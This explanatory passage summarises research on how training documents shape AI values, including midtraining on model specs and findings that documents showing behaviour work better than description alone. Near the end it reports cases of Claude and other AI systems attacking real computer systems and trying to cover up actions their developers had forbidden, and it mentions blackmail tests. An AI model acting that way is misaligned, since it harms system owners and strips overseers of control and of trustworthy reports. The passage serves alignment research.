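Earlier training documents can determine what a model learns when later examples leave a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them identically. The models ended up with different values.

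Documents also seem to work better when they show the behaviour as well as describing it. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. In their largest model, training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when an equal amount of general description replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying the rules. A story in which an AI accepts being switched off may therefore influence a model more than an essay that says it should.

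In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a somewhat less optimistic view than *Teaching Claude Why*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The remark is about much more than stories, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the tests. Even so, Lindsey lists recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden.
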